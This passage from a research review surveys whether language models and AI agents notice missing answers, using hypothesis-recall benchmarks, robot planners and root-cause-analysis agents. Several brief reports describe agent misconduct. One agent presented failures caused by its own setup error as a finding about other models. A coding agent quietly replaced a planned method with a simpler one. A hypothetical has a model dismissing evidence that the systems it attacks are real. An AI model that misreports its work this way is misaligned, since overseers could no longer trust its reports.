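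All this supports the objection, but obedience can't explain every false answer. Models still give many of them when "none" is a printed choice that they can pick without breaking any convention. How often they pick it also depends on the wrong choices. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that classify photographs. With plausible wrong choices, Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked "none of the above" for only about 3 to 4 percent of photographs whose correct label was missing. When the wrong choices in a dog test came from unrelated subjects, it picked "none" almost every time. A model that was only following the format would have failed in both cases.

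Handler and colleagues also tested the five models without a list of choices. When patients' messages left out important details but showed no sign of danger, the models answered without asking for more information 73 to 96 percent of the time. This evidence is indirect, since the messages lacked facts rather than a correct option, but it shows that the models also answer too soon outside multiple-choice questions.

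The format can also affect the model's reasoning. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models answered questions about what characters in a story believe. When they were given answer choices, they often looked for reasons to support one instead of working through the story. They were more accurate without the choices. An engineer could therefore ask a model for its own diagnosis before showing it a list, then check whether that diagnosis is on the list. She should also read the model's explanation, because it may contain a warning, such as "3 is not among the choices", that is missing from the final letter answer.

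### Lists the model wrote itself

When a model writes its own list of answers, the correct one may not be on it. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used Google's PaLM 2 to sample four answers to a question. They turned these into a multiple-choice question, added "none of the above" (similar to the "an option not listed here" that a robot planner can include), and asked the same model to choose. They used the probability of "none of the above" as a measure of doubt about the best of the sampled answers.

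On questions about common misconceptions, adding the "none" choice raised the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.53 to 0.73. Accuracy stayed at 58 percent because the method still returned the best sampled answer and changed only its confidence score. Asking PaLM 2 whether a single answer was correct worked about as well, with an AUROC of 0.74, and combining the two methods gave 0.75. The "none" choice therefore fixed a weakness in the multiple-choice format but added little to what a direct question already achieved.

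Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, developed the idea further. Their method works in four steps:

1. The model gives its main answer and then several more samples.
2. A smaller language model groups answers that are compatible in meaning.
3. Each group becomes one choice in a multiple-choice question, with "none of the above" at the end.
4. The probability that the original model gives to the choice containing its main answer becomes the confidence score.

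The grouping matters because two wordings of the same answer would otherwise split the probability between them. On trivia questions, the method had an AUROC of 0.94 with Qwen2.5-32B and eight extra samples, compared with 0.84 for semantic entropy and 0.89 for asking whether the main answer was true. Without the grouping, the AUROC fell to 0.87. Two extra samples were nearly as good as eight, with an AUROC of 0.93.

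Unlike semantic entropy, this method can still indicate uncertainty when all the samples agree. If every run of the web service agent names memory as the cause, the agent still has to choose between memory and "none of the above". But the model that generated the list also judges it, so it will probably not correct a firm misconception. Cao and colleagues tested their method without grouping and without extra samples, but those tests don't show how much the "none" choice contributes. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

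A model's separate confidences in competing answers can add up to more than 100 percent, as in the example of Kang Ji-hwan's birth year. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports this total for MMLU questions, which have four choices and only one right answer. The study tested six open models with three measures of confidence. The conversation presented each choice as the model's own answer in one version of the test and as the user's suggestion in the other. Depending on the confidence measure, the average total was about 198 to 315 percent for the model's "own" answers and 135 to 243 percent for the user's suggestions.

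Totals this high can hide a missing option. Suppose the agent gives 60 percent each to memory, the network, the release and an expired certificate, for a total of 240 percent. If it never lists the certificate, the other three still add up to 180 percent. An engineer who relies on a total below 100 percent to signal a missing option would get no warning.

The difference between "own" and user answers also appeared on questions without printed choices, and in a smaller test of GPT-5.2. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for its confidence. The engineer would paste the agent's diagnosis into a new message as if it were her own. This should make the agent less overconfident about each cause, but its confidence in all the causes could still add up to well over 100 percent.

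## How many of the valid hypotheses AI systems propose

A model's ability to notice gaps in its list of hypotheses matters less if the list is nearly complete. Recall measures the share of all valid hypotheses that the list contains. Researchers can't calculate it for a real server failure or an unexplained illness, because nobody knows how many valid hypotheses exist. They therefore build problems whose valid answers they know, either because a program can list them all or because they planted the answers themselves.

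### Problems with a complete answer list

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three kinds of puzzle that have many correct answers. In the first, a model sees what happens when an experimenter disturbs each part of a system. It must propose causal graphs, which are diagrams whose arrows show which part affects which. Suppose disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes only C, and disturbing C changes nothing else. Exactly two graphs explain this. One has arrows from A to B and from B to C, and the other adds an arrow straight from A to C.

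In the second puzzle, the model gets a top view of a structure of blocks and must propose how high each stack is. If three squares hold blocks and each stack can be one, two or three blocks high, 27 structures match the view. In the third puzzle, which is about inheritance, the model gets data on whether each parent and their offspring have a trait. It must propose logical rules, built from operators such as "and", "or" and "not", that predict the offspring's trait from the parents' traits.

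A program lists every valid hypothesis for each puzzle, and the model usually makes as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses. Chen and colleagues then calculate three figures:

- Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations.
- Uniqueness is the share of proposals that don't repeat an earlier one.
- Recovery is the number of different valid proposals divided by the number of valid hypotheses, which is the same as recall.

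Suppose there are ten valid hypotheses and a model makes ten proposals. Nine of the proposals are valid, but they cover only four of the ten hypotheses, so validity is 90 percent and recovery is 40 percent.

The strongest models solved the original graph and block puzzles almost completely, so the researchers gave them larger ones.

| Model | Recovery, original graph puzzles (hardest level) | Recovery, 160 valid graphs | Recovery, 27 valid block structures | Recovery, 125 valid block structures |
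|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 71% | 99% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 72% | 95% | 65% |
| Grok-4 | 100% | 58% | 100% | 79% |

In the larger puzzles, every proposal from all three models was valid, so checking each proposal individually would have revealed no mistakes. But if the 160 graphs were equally likely to be true, GPT-5's list would have omitted the true one 29 percent of the time.

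A model whose proposals are more often valid can still find fewer of the valid hypotheses. On the hardest inheritance puzzles, 68 percent of GPT-4o's proposals were valid, compared with 65 percent of GPT-5's, but GPT-4o recovered 14 percent of the valid rules and GPT-5 recovered 48 percent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better on puzzles of the same size.

### Why repeated draws find so few hypotheses

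A model that puts most of its probability on a few valid hypotheses will take many draws to find the others. If a valid hypothesis h has probability p_h per draw, it appears at least once in N independent draws with probability 1 − (1 − p_h)^N, the formula used earlier for the expired certificate. Summing this over all valid hypotheses gives the expected number of different ones found.

Now suppose that K favorites hold a share a of the probability. Each favorite adds at most 1 to the sum, so together they add at most K. Each other hypothesis adds at most N × p_h, because its chance of appearing at least once can't exceed the average number of times it appears. The probabilities of these other hypotheses total 1 − a, so together they add at most N(1 − a). Therefore

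expected number of different hypotheses ≤ K + N(1 − a).

If 20 of the 160 graphs hold 95 percent of the probability, 160 draws yield at most 20 + 160 × 0.05 = 28 distinct graphs on average. Recall is therefore under 18 percent, even though every draw is valid. Finding half of the graphs would take at least 1,200 draws.

The bound can explain at most part of the results in the table. Even if a model gave all 160 graphs the same probability, 160 independent draws would find only about 63 percent of them, because many draws would repeat earlier ones. GPT-5 and Gemini found more than that, which was possible because each request included the model's earlier proposals, so the draws weren't independent. The bound applies best to a model that answers the same prompt afresh each time, but the table shows that models also repeat themselves when the prompt includes their earlier answers.

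Chen and colleagues also tripled the number of proposals on the hardest inheritance puzzles. Recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4, fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and fell by 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra proposals can't remove a hypothesis that a run has already found, so the falls must come from differences between runs. Gemini's recovery had a standard deviation of about 13 points at the usual number of proposals, so the result is better evidence that tripling didn't reliably help than that it did harm. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, made no consistent difference either.

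### Asking for more complicated hypotheses

The models tended to propose simple hypotheses. In one set of inheritance puzzles, none of the seven models found any valid rule with more than three operators. The researchers then asked for rules with no operators, exactly one, and so on.

| Model | Recovery of all rules, ordinary requests | Recovery of all rules, requests by complexity | Recovery of complex rules, requests by complexity |
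|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 31% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 33% | 37% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18% | 26% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 5% | 3% |

The method helped four models and hurt three. The losses arose partly because requests for complex rules used up proposals that would otherwise have found simple ones. The percentages are consistent with totals of 49 simple and 29 complex rules, so each 3 percent figure represents one rule. The researchers also divided the requests according to how many valid rules existed at each level of complexity, which a scientist with a new problem wouldn't know.

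The missing complex rules may matter less than the figures suggest. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only 16 different sets of predictions, so most of the 78 rules must make the same predictions as another rule. For example, "the mother has the trait" is logically equivalent to "the mother has the trait, and at least one parent has it", but the scoring treats them as different, even though no observation of parents and offspring could show which was right. The causal graphs are better evidence that models omit real alternatives, because an experimenter could test whether the direct arrow exists by holding B fixed, disturbing A and seeing whether C still changes.

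Results on real data were similarly mixed. For a group of six yeast genes, GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every rule that fit the experiments. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 86 percent of them, and the other three models found none.

### Confidence in incomplete lists

A short list does less harm if the model flags it as incomplete. In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this, using a benchmark called MuSoBench. They asked models for every solution to a problem and then for their confidence in the answer, from 0 to 100. One task was to find all class timetables without conflicts between rooms, teachers and courses. The other was to find every group of numbers in a list that adds up to a target. For example, the list 8, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 38, 40, 45, 48 contains five groups that add up to 62, including 14 + 48 and 8 + 16 + 38, so a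 model that finds three of them has a recall of 60 percent.

On the timetables, the gap between confidence and recall averaged more than 78 points for models that reasoned only briefly. In each of the three model families, the gap was at least 18 points smaller for models trained to reason at length. Among these, OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap below 10 points, while Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 had gaps above 56.

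The question about confidence was ambiguous, since a model could think it asked whether the listed solutions were correct, not whether the list was complete. But this ambiguity can't fully explain the gap between confidence and recall. On timetables, Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode had a recall of 10 percent and a gap of 77 points, which implies an average confidence of about 87 percent. Only 55 percent of the timetables it listed were correct, so its confidence was too high on either interpretation.

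When asked to check and supplement their lists, models that reasoned briefly found at most another 0.3 percent of the valid solutions, and those that reasoned at length found only another 0.5 to 3 percent. But a more pointed hint, "Wait, there may be other solutions," markedly improved the lists of models that reasoned briefly.

Combining separate runs helped much more. When Guan and colleagues pooled answers from 32 runs of Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, recall rose from 10 to 50 percent on timetables and from 21 to 51 percent on number groups. Pooling can also add wrong answers. The share of listed number groups that were correct fell from 86 to 73 percent, although it rose for timetables.

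If every timetable had an independent 10 percent chance of appearing in each run, 32 runs would have found about 97 percent of them. They found half that, so they must have kept finding many of the same timetables while rarely or never producing others. Pooling runs may still work better than extending one list, which is what Chen and colleagues did, because earlier answers don't influence each new run. But the two studies used different tasks, and going from one run to 32 is a much larger increase than tripling the number of proposals.

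### Searching a table for unknown causes

In these puzzles, the kind of answer required is clear, but a scientist with a large dataset may not know which variables matter or how many causes there are. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, a benchmark in which a system receives only a table and an outcome, such as whether a customer leaves, and must work out what affects that outcome.

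The benchmark has 15 tables, each with 53 to 65 variables and one to ten million rows. The researchers took the variables and their typical values from real datasets but generated new data with 351 planted mechanisms. For example, customers who haven't bought anything for more than 47 days might be six percentage points more likely to leave. Because the researchers wrote the causal model behind the data, they can test any claim by changing a variable in the simulation and measuring the effect. A correct claim therefore counts toward a system's precision even if it doesn't match a planted mechanism.

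A strong cause can dominate such a search, so that a system keeps finding new versions of it and misses weaker causes. The same researchers built an agent, HypAgent, that subtracts what it has already explained:

1. The agent fits a simple model of the outcome using the variables in every hypothesis accepted so far, and subtracts the model's predictions. What is left is called the residual.
2. A language model proposes six directions that might explain the residual.
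3. The agent checks each one on 1,000 rows by calculating how much of the residual's variance the proposed variable accounts for. It discards any below 2 percent and keeps the best of the rest.
4. The language model then writes code to examine that variable in the full table, looking for thresholds, affected subgroups and other variables that change its effect.
5. The agent accepts the resulting hypothesis if the data confirm its direction and the effect is still above two percentage points after adjusting for 12 related variables. It then returns to the first step, and stops when no proposal passes the third.

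If discounts explain most purchases, for instance, subtracting their effect makes a smaller effect of delivery time easier to see.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HypAgent | 47% | 51% |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 31% | 39% |
| Language model given a ranking of predictive variables | 20% | 40% |
| Language model that can't run code | 18% | 33% |
| Ranking variables by correlation | 0% | 1% |

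Without the subtraction step, HypAgent produced 69 percent more duplicates and its recall fell by 12 percentage points. Without the detailed examination in the fourth and fifth steps, its recall fell by 36 points.

HypAgent missed 172 of the 351 mechanisms. In 53 cases, it never identified the relevant variable. In the other 119, it identified a relevant variable but described its effect wrongly, with the wrong form in 87 cases and the wrong size in 32. The scoring was strict about size. A claim had to be within 10 percent of the true effect, so for an effect of six percentage points it had to be between 5.4 and 6.6.

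By this count, omission caused less than a third of the misses. But the benchmark treats the same variable in a different form as a different mechanism. By that rule, the 87 errors of form are also omissions, and the correct mechanism was missing from the list in 140 of the 172 cases. The narrower count is still useful in practice because an analyst who knows that delivery time matters can study it further, but she wouldn't know to study a variable that never came up.

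The 2 percent threshold may also discard real causes after the language model has proposed them. If half of all customers leave, and a variable divides customers into two equal groups whose departure rates differ by six points, that variable explains only 0.36 percent of the variance. A variable that raises departures in one group and lowers them equally in another can explain none. But removing this check lowered recall by 13 points, because the agent then spent its effort on weaker leads.

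Recall might be lower for mechanisms that language models rarely propose. The researchers chose the planted mechanisms from candidates proposed by Claude Opus 4.8, and all the systems that used a language model used Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models are related, so they may tend to propose the same kinds of mechanism.

### How AI scientists generate and rank hypotheses

Researchers also build AI scientists, systems that form hypotheses, test them and revise their conclusions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces them to Adam, a robot that represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in formal logic and ran experiments to distinguish between them. In Co-Scientist, a newer system from Google, several language-model agents generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. Debate and ranking help the system choose among hypotheses but can't add one that no agent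 has proposed.

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) had an agent record every hypothesis, each piece of evidence and every change in its confidence. In one run, the agent had to explain which crystal structures a simulation favors for a family of compounds. It proposed 16 hypotheses, some new and others made by refining or merging earlier ones, and ended with a merged rule to which it assigned a 97 percent probability.

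Across three such tasks, new hypotheses started with an average confidence of 35 percent and merged ones with 81 percent. Every hypothesis that started above 70 percent ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi say the agent may have chosen its favorites well or may have tested them too gently. A missing rival hypothesis could also explain this result, because the agent would have had no reason to test for it. The final rules correctly predicted structures for compounds the agent hadn't yet examined, which is better evidence for the rules than the agent's confidence.

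An AI scientist's method of generating ideas also limits what it can propose. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe a system that generated ideas by combining insights from two papers at a time, then used four reviewing prompts to help narrow them down. Of the four ideas they pursued, one led to an accepted paper and three failed. In one of the failures, the idea had survived the ranking, but training ran too slowly and the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one.

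Trehan and Chopra link this preference for familiar methods to models' training data. They cite the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who worked with GPT-5 Pro on problems posed by Paul Erdős. The model suggested plausible strategies but was often too confident that existing methods would work. Mathematicians seldom publish explanations of why an obvious approach fails, so models have little chance to learn when to look for another.

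Newer models still have related weaknesses. In a November assessment by the research group Epoch AI, none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch sets for its employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. In an earlier round, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

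One of those experiments contains a clear example of a missing option. GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output length that was too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities instead of the result of a mistake in its own setup.

Other tests show less clearly whether an agent never had an idea or had it and abandoned it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that they hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach, although they finished with more than half of their model-use budget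 unspent. In their own reviews, the agents identified many of the problems that experts later raised, but responded by adding caveats to their findings and didn't find a better alternative.

### Finding options that people have missed

AI systems can also propose options that people have missed. In 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra resolved nine open conjectures in a test by Khaitan and colleagues, using arguments that mathematicians had not found. These results don't show how many of the valid options the model found. A single valid argument is enough to settle a conjecture, but a doctor or an engineer may need one particular explanation rather than any plausible one.

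Some missing options are combinations of facts that people already know separately. King describes how, in 1986, Don Swanson connected research on fish oil and blood viscosity with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder that no publication had directly linked to fish oil. No person can read all the relevant papers, so a machine that can search far more of them has an advantage in finding such combinations. But according to King, no one has yet solved the problem of how a machine can invent concepts that its designers didn't give it.

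Spelda and Stritecky argue in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?* that machine learning could reduce the number of unconceived alternatives, the problem Stanford raised about scientific theories. They attribute part of the problem to habits of thought that scientists share. A model that learns directly from the evidence might not have those habits, so it could generate phenomena that are compatible with the evidence but that scientists hadn't imagined. Scientists could then check whether their theory allows for these phenomena. If it does, they have more reason to trust it.

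Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that the proposal can't separate theories that make identical predictions, that a person still has to turn the generated phenomena into a theory, and that the results depend on the design of the model. For Mercury, a model trained on planetary positions might have generated orbits that nobody had observed, but a scientist would still have had to think of curved spacetime. The argument is also weaker for language models than for models trained on measurements, because language models learn mostly from human writing and may pick up people's habits of thought.

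## Plans and diagnoses limited by the agent's own candidates

An agent investigating a fault usually checks the causes it already has in mind, so it may never find evidence for a cause it didn't list. Suppose the web service agent can run four checks and wants the most informative one. A standard measure is expected information gain, which is how much a check reduces the entropy of the agent's probabilities on average, in bits. Assume the first three checks below each detect their own cause 95 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time, and that reading the certificate's expiry date is always conclusive.

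| Check | Gain with three listed causes | Gain after adding the certificate at 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory graph | 0.62 bits | 0.63 bits |
| Network test | 0.49 bits | 0.49 bits |
| Release test | 0.30 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Certificate's expiry date | 0 bits | 0.14 bits |

If an agent lists three possible causes of a failure and omits an expired certificate, checking the certificate's expiry date has no expected information gain, because none of the three makes an expired certificate more or less likely. Adding the expired certificate to the list with even a 2 percent probability gives the check some value, and since it takes a single command, it may be worth running first. Language models seldom calculate information gain, but an agent that only tests its own hypotheses will also miss the expired certificate unless it finds it by accident or looks around more widely.

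### KnowNo and the option not listed

Robot planners were an early attempt to deal with this. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot that plans with a language model should consult a person. In their main example, someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

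1. The language model reads the instruction, a description of the scene and some examples from other scenes. It then writes four different next steps, labelled A to D.
2. A program adds a fifth choice, E, "an option not listed here".
3. The model answers the resulting multiple-choice question, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
4. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
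5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person chooses among them.

The researchers used conformal prediction to set the threshold from 400 scenes they had labelled with the correct letter. The method guarantees that the robot will complete at least a chosen share of new tasks, such as 85 percent. This guarantee holds with 99 percent probability over the choice of the 400 scenes. Conformal prediction requires new scenes to resemble the labelled ones, and this guarantee also requires the person to answer correctly. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates the whole sequence using the correct step with the lowest score. It needed 10 to 24 percent less human help than the methods it was compared with.

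Suppose the person wants a glass bowl that is still in the cupboard, and none of the four plans mentions it. The correct answer is E, and the outcome depends on which options pass the threshold.

| Options that remain | Result |
|---|---|
| One listed plan | The robot carries out a wrong plan without asking |
| Several listed plans, but not E | The person sees that none is right and stops the robot |
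| E and at least one listed plan | The person tells the robot about the glass bowl |

If only E remains, the robot has no plan to carry out, so it would still need a person's help. KnowNo lets the robot ask someone who knows the answer, but it doesn't find the missing plan.

The guarantee limits the first two outcomes only as part of the overall failure rate. Suppose the right plan is missing in 10 of every 100 scenes and the target is 85 percent. A robot that never keeps E can still meet the target by keeping the right plan in 85 of the other 90 scenes, even though it fails in all 10 where the plan is missing. If the plan is missing in 20 scenes, the robot can't reach 85 percent without keeping E in some of them, so calibration lowers the threshold. Models often give "none of the above" too little probability, as the tests with deleted answers showed, so the threshold may have to fall so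 far that many wrong plans also pass. The robot will then ask for help more often.

### Listing every action in advance

Later planners changed where the options come from. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, applied KnowNo's approach to teams of robots. They found that a single model struggled to write valid options for a larger team, and its plans often ended with "other option, not listed". Their planner, S-ATLAS, lists every skill a robot can apply to every known object, and the model chooses from that list instead of writing its own options.

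Considering every combination of actions for the whole team at once would be impractical. If each of five robots has 10 possible actions, there are 100,000 combinations. S-ATLAS instead lets the robots choose one after another, so each considers only its own 10 actions and takes account of the choices already made. If more than one action remains for a robot, the team can restart the round in a different order before asking a person.

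When a program writes out the full list of actions, the model can't leave one off, but the list is complete only for the skills and objects that the designer supplied. S-ATLAS assumes that every object's location is known and that the robots' skills are enough to complete the task. If nobody has entered the glass bowl in the cupboard into the system, no action on the list will involve it.

### Candidate lists as a ceiling on diagnosis

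A company can similarly list all the services and sensors it runs, so a program that looks for the faulty one needn't invent candidates. But there may be hundreds of them, and some systems shorten the list before a language model sees it. Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, measured how much this reduces accuracy. They split accuracy into the two factors described at the start, generation and selection. Accuracy can't exceed the share of short lists that contain the true cause.

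The researchers first listed 15 candidates by picking the readings that had risen furthest above normal. These lists contained the true cause in 98 to 100 percent of cases for microservices (online systems built from many small programs), but in only 35 to 64 percent for industrial systems such as water treatment plants.

The difference comes from how the faults show up. In the microservice tests, the experimenters injected faults such as an overloaded processor, which pushed up the faulty service's own readings. In a plant, a valve that sticks in one position may have a perfectly steady reading while water levels elsewhere change. Ranking readings by the size of their change then places the effects above the cause. When the researchers also used which readings had changed earliest and which devices had switched state, the industrial figures rose to 63 to 67 percent. About a third of the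 causes were still missing from the list before the language model began to rank it.

In October 2026, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues) tested the resulting system, DecompRCA, on a wider range of microservice faults, using 90 cases from eight public datasets. It compared DecompRCA with agents that had more freedom to explore. The table shows how often each method's first answer was correct, averaged over GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Codex ran only with the first two models.

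| Method | What the language model reads | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, a general coding agent | Whatever it looks up with its own code | 77.2% |
| SQL agent | Whatever it looks up with its own database queries | 72.8% |
| Single call | A broad package of evidence that fixed rules select | 65.3% |
| Flow-of-Action (FoA) | What a written procedure tells it to check | 53.3% |
| NSigma | No language model; ranks readings by how far they rise | 38.9% |
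| DecompRCA | A program's list of at most 15 candidates | 28.5% |

DecompRCA's list contained the true cause in 57.8 percent of cases, and it ranked that cause first in about half of them. Even with perfect ranking, it would have scored below the single call, the weakest of the three simple methods. The true cause was missing from the list in 42 percent of cases and listed but not ranked first in another 29 percent, so omission accounts for almost 60 percent of its failures.

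That ceiling was far below the 98 to 100 percent in the earlier microservice tests, probably because the new cases included more faults that don't raise the faulty service's own readings. On outages, errors, configuration faults and broken network connections, where the evidence is mostly in logs and other records, NSigma was right 15 percent of the time. The SQL agent and Codex were each right 67 percent of the time with Luna.

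One limit of the comparison is that a program made DecompRCA's list, so its result shows the harm a bad short list can do, but not how often a language model would omit the same causes. Muhammad and colleagues built the system to test their way of measuring failures, not as a finished product. Bi and colleagues had to rebuild it from the published description, though their version reproduced the original results on one dataset. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that restricting what agents read lowers accuracy. To show that, they would need to remove the restrictions from one agent and retest it.

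### How a restricted search misses the cause

One case shows how a restriction can hide a cause. In an online shop, the inventory service's network address no longer led to any running program. Requests from the shopping cart failed, and the cart's logs recorded many refused connections. The inventory service logged no errors because it had stopped receiving requests.

FoA matched the incident to a general procedure that had no step for reading logs, and after one round it named the cart as the cause. Another agent, mABC, followed the chain of requests from the shop's front page and also stopped at the cart, because no requests went on to the inventory service. NSigma looks for readings that rise, so it ranked the collapse in the inventory service's requests 372nd out of 373.

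The SQL agent started more broadly. It listed the available data, counted failed requests by service, and searched all the logs for errors. The search found 1,291 lines in which the inventory service had refused the cart's connection. The inventory service became a candidate because of what the agent read, and the agent then tested it by checking how many requests the service was receiving. They had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to none, and the agent gave the right answer. The same approach would help with an expired certificate, since a search of all the logs would probably find the failed handshakes.

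Examining more of a system's components isn't enough on its own, however. When Bi and colleagues replaced Luna with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, the SQL agent gained 14 points of accuracy and Codex gained 18, though both examined a smaller share of the components. Raising the reasoning effort made them examine more components but added only 2 to 4 points. In each comparison, the agents queried the true cause in only two to five more cases out of 100, so most of the stronger model's advantage must have come from better use of the evidence.

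Faults in the host machines show a similar pattern. The agents mentioned the right machine in 85 to 90 percent of runs but mostly blamed a program running on it. When agents can explore freely, many of the remaining errors therefore come from choosing the wrong candidate after considering the right one. An engineer can only learn this from a record of what the agent examined, because the final answer looks the same whether the agent rejected the right candidate or never considered it.

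### Anchoring on an early hypothesis

Some researchers have read such records to find out why agents fail. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 500 simulated microservice faults and listed 12 common failures. One is "anchor lock", in which an agent keeps an early hypothesis despite later evidence against it. Two of the researchers examined every failed run of the agent ThinkDepth.ai with two language models. The table gives four of the 12 failures, and a run could show more than one.

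| Failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 failed runs) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 28% | 35% |
| Never checked the resources or running state of a specific component | 34% | 64% |
| Trusted the strongest signal without asking whether it was a cause or a symptom | 42% | 33% |
| Misunderstood what a reading meant | 86% | 62% |

Anchor lock therefore occurred in 14 failed runs with Sonnet and 36 with Qwen, or about 3 and 7 percent of each model's 500 runs. These figures exclude any successful runs in which the agent held on to an early hypothesis that happened to be right.

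Anchor lock can occur whether or not the right cause was ever on the agent's list. An agent that blames memory and ignores contrary evidence may have considered the certificate and rejected it, or may never have thought of it. The second row of the table is closer to a missing option, but an agent can also fail to check a cause it has listed. In one run, the agent reached the faulty service, didn't look at its metrics, and went back to blame the service that showed the symptoms.

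Dismissal is clearer in a hypothetical security test. Suppose the testers tell a model that the systems it is attacking are simulated, but a configuration mistake has connected the model to real ones. If the model notices evidence that the systems are real but still concludes they are simulated, it has considered the right hypothesis and dismissed it.

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, define anchoring bias as fixing on one hypothesis too early and neglecting to explore alternatives, which is closer to the missing-option problem. They tested six open models on two microservice systems and had GPT-5 label 3,073 of the resulting records for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Anchoring was more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen 3 models. Runs that showed it were at least 15 percentage points less likely to include a correct diagnosis. Part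 of that gap may arise because difficult faults make both anchoring and wrong answers more likely. All six models are older than those in the comparison by Bi and colleagues, so newer models may anchor less often.

The information an agent receives at the start can narrow its search too. When Riddell and colleagues removed the alerts about requests between services, the models often did better at tracing how a fault could have spread, by up to 28 percentage points. With those alerts present, the models concentrated on which service called which and ignored other connections, such as which programs shared a machine.

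GoS, one of the agents that Lu and colleagues tested, is designed to write its hypotheses at the start, collect evidence at most three times, and test only the most credible hypothesis. It was right in 48.2 percent of cases, compared with 79.2 percent for ThinkDepth.ai, which used the same Qwen model but kept making new queries as evidence came in. ThinkDepth.ai also processed about 19 times as much text per case, which may explain part of the difference.

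To reduce these failures, the same researchers built an add-on called DiagGuard. One part gives the agent a profile of the available data before its first query, which can draw its attention to areas it would otherwise overlook. Another part prompts the agent to check its reasoning before it starts and again before it answers. On 400 incidents with ByteDance's Doubao model, accuracy rose from 43.5 percent to 48.0 percent with the profile alone, 47.6 percent with the checks alone, and 52.5 percent with both.

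In one of these incidents, the fault was in a storage machine's disk. Without DiagGuard, the agent focused on an advertising service that constantly produced alerts and never looked at the storage machines. With DiagGuard, the agent went on to examine them and found the fault. Such a profile doesn't name hypotheses, so the agent still has to work out what the data mean, and a cause that leaves no trace in the data would remain hidden.

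### Stopping too early with the right answer on the list

An agent can also go wrong by answering before it has enough evidence, even when the right answer is on its list. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, isolated this error with 1,050 medical cases, each with ten possible diagnoses that include the right one. The model receives one finding at a time, about 26 per case on average, and after each finding it must either answer or wait. Three other language models marked the point at which the findings first ruled out the nine wrong diagnoses, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. An answer before that point counts as premature.

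Qwen3-8B answered prematurely in 99 percent of cases, Qwen3.8-27B in 37 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 25 percent. Extended reasoning made this worse. With it on, all seven models tested answered prematurely in at least 94 percent of cases, and Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 73 to 37 percent. In the mathematics tests with deleted answers, reasoning had helped models detect the omission. A mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it, but in the diagnostic cases the models had only the first few findings and could reason their way to an unsupported diagnosis.

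The researchers then made the models wait until the marked point before answering. In cases that a model had originally answered too early, accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. The ten diagnoses were the same as before, so the models had been able to find the right one but had stopped too soon. In the original runs that had continued to the marked point, the models gave the right diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86.

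Waiting wouldn't help in the same way if the right diagnosis were missing from a fixed list. New findings would only move probability among the wrong diagnoses, as more tosses did for the coin whose true rate the model had not considered. An engineer can use this difference to find out why her agent misdiagnosed an incident. She can give it all the evidence and have it choose again, first from its original list and then with the true cause added. If it picks the true cause from the original list, it had stopped too early, but if it succeeds only after she adds the cause, the list was incomplete.

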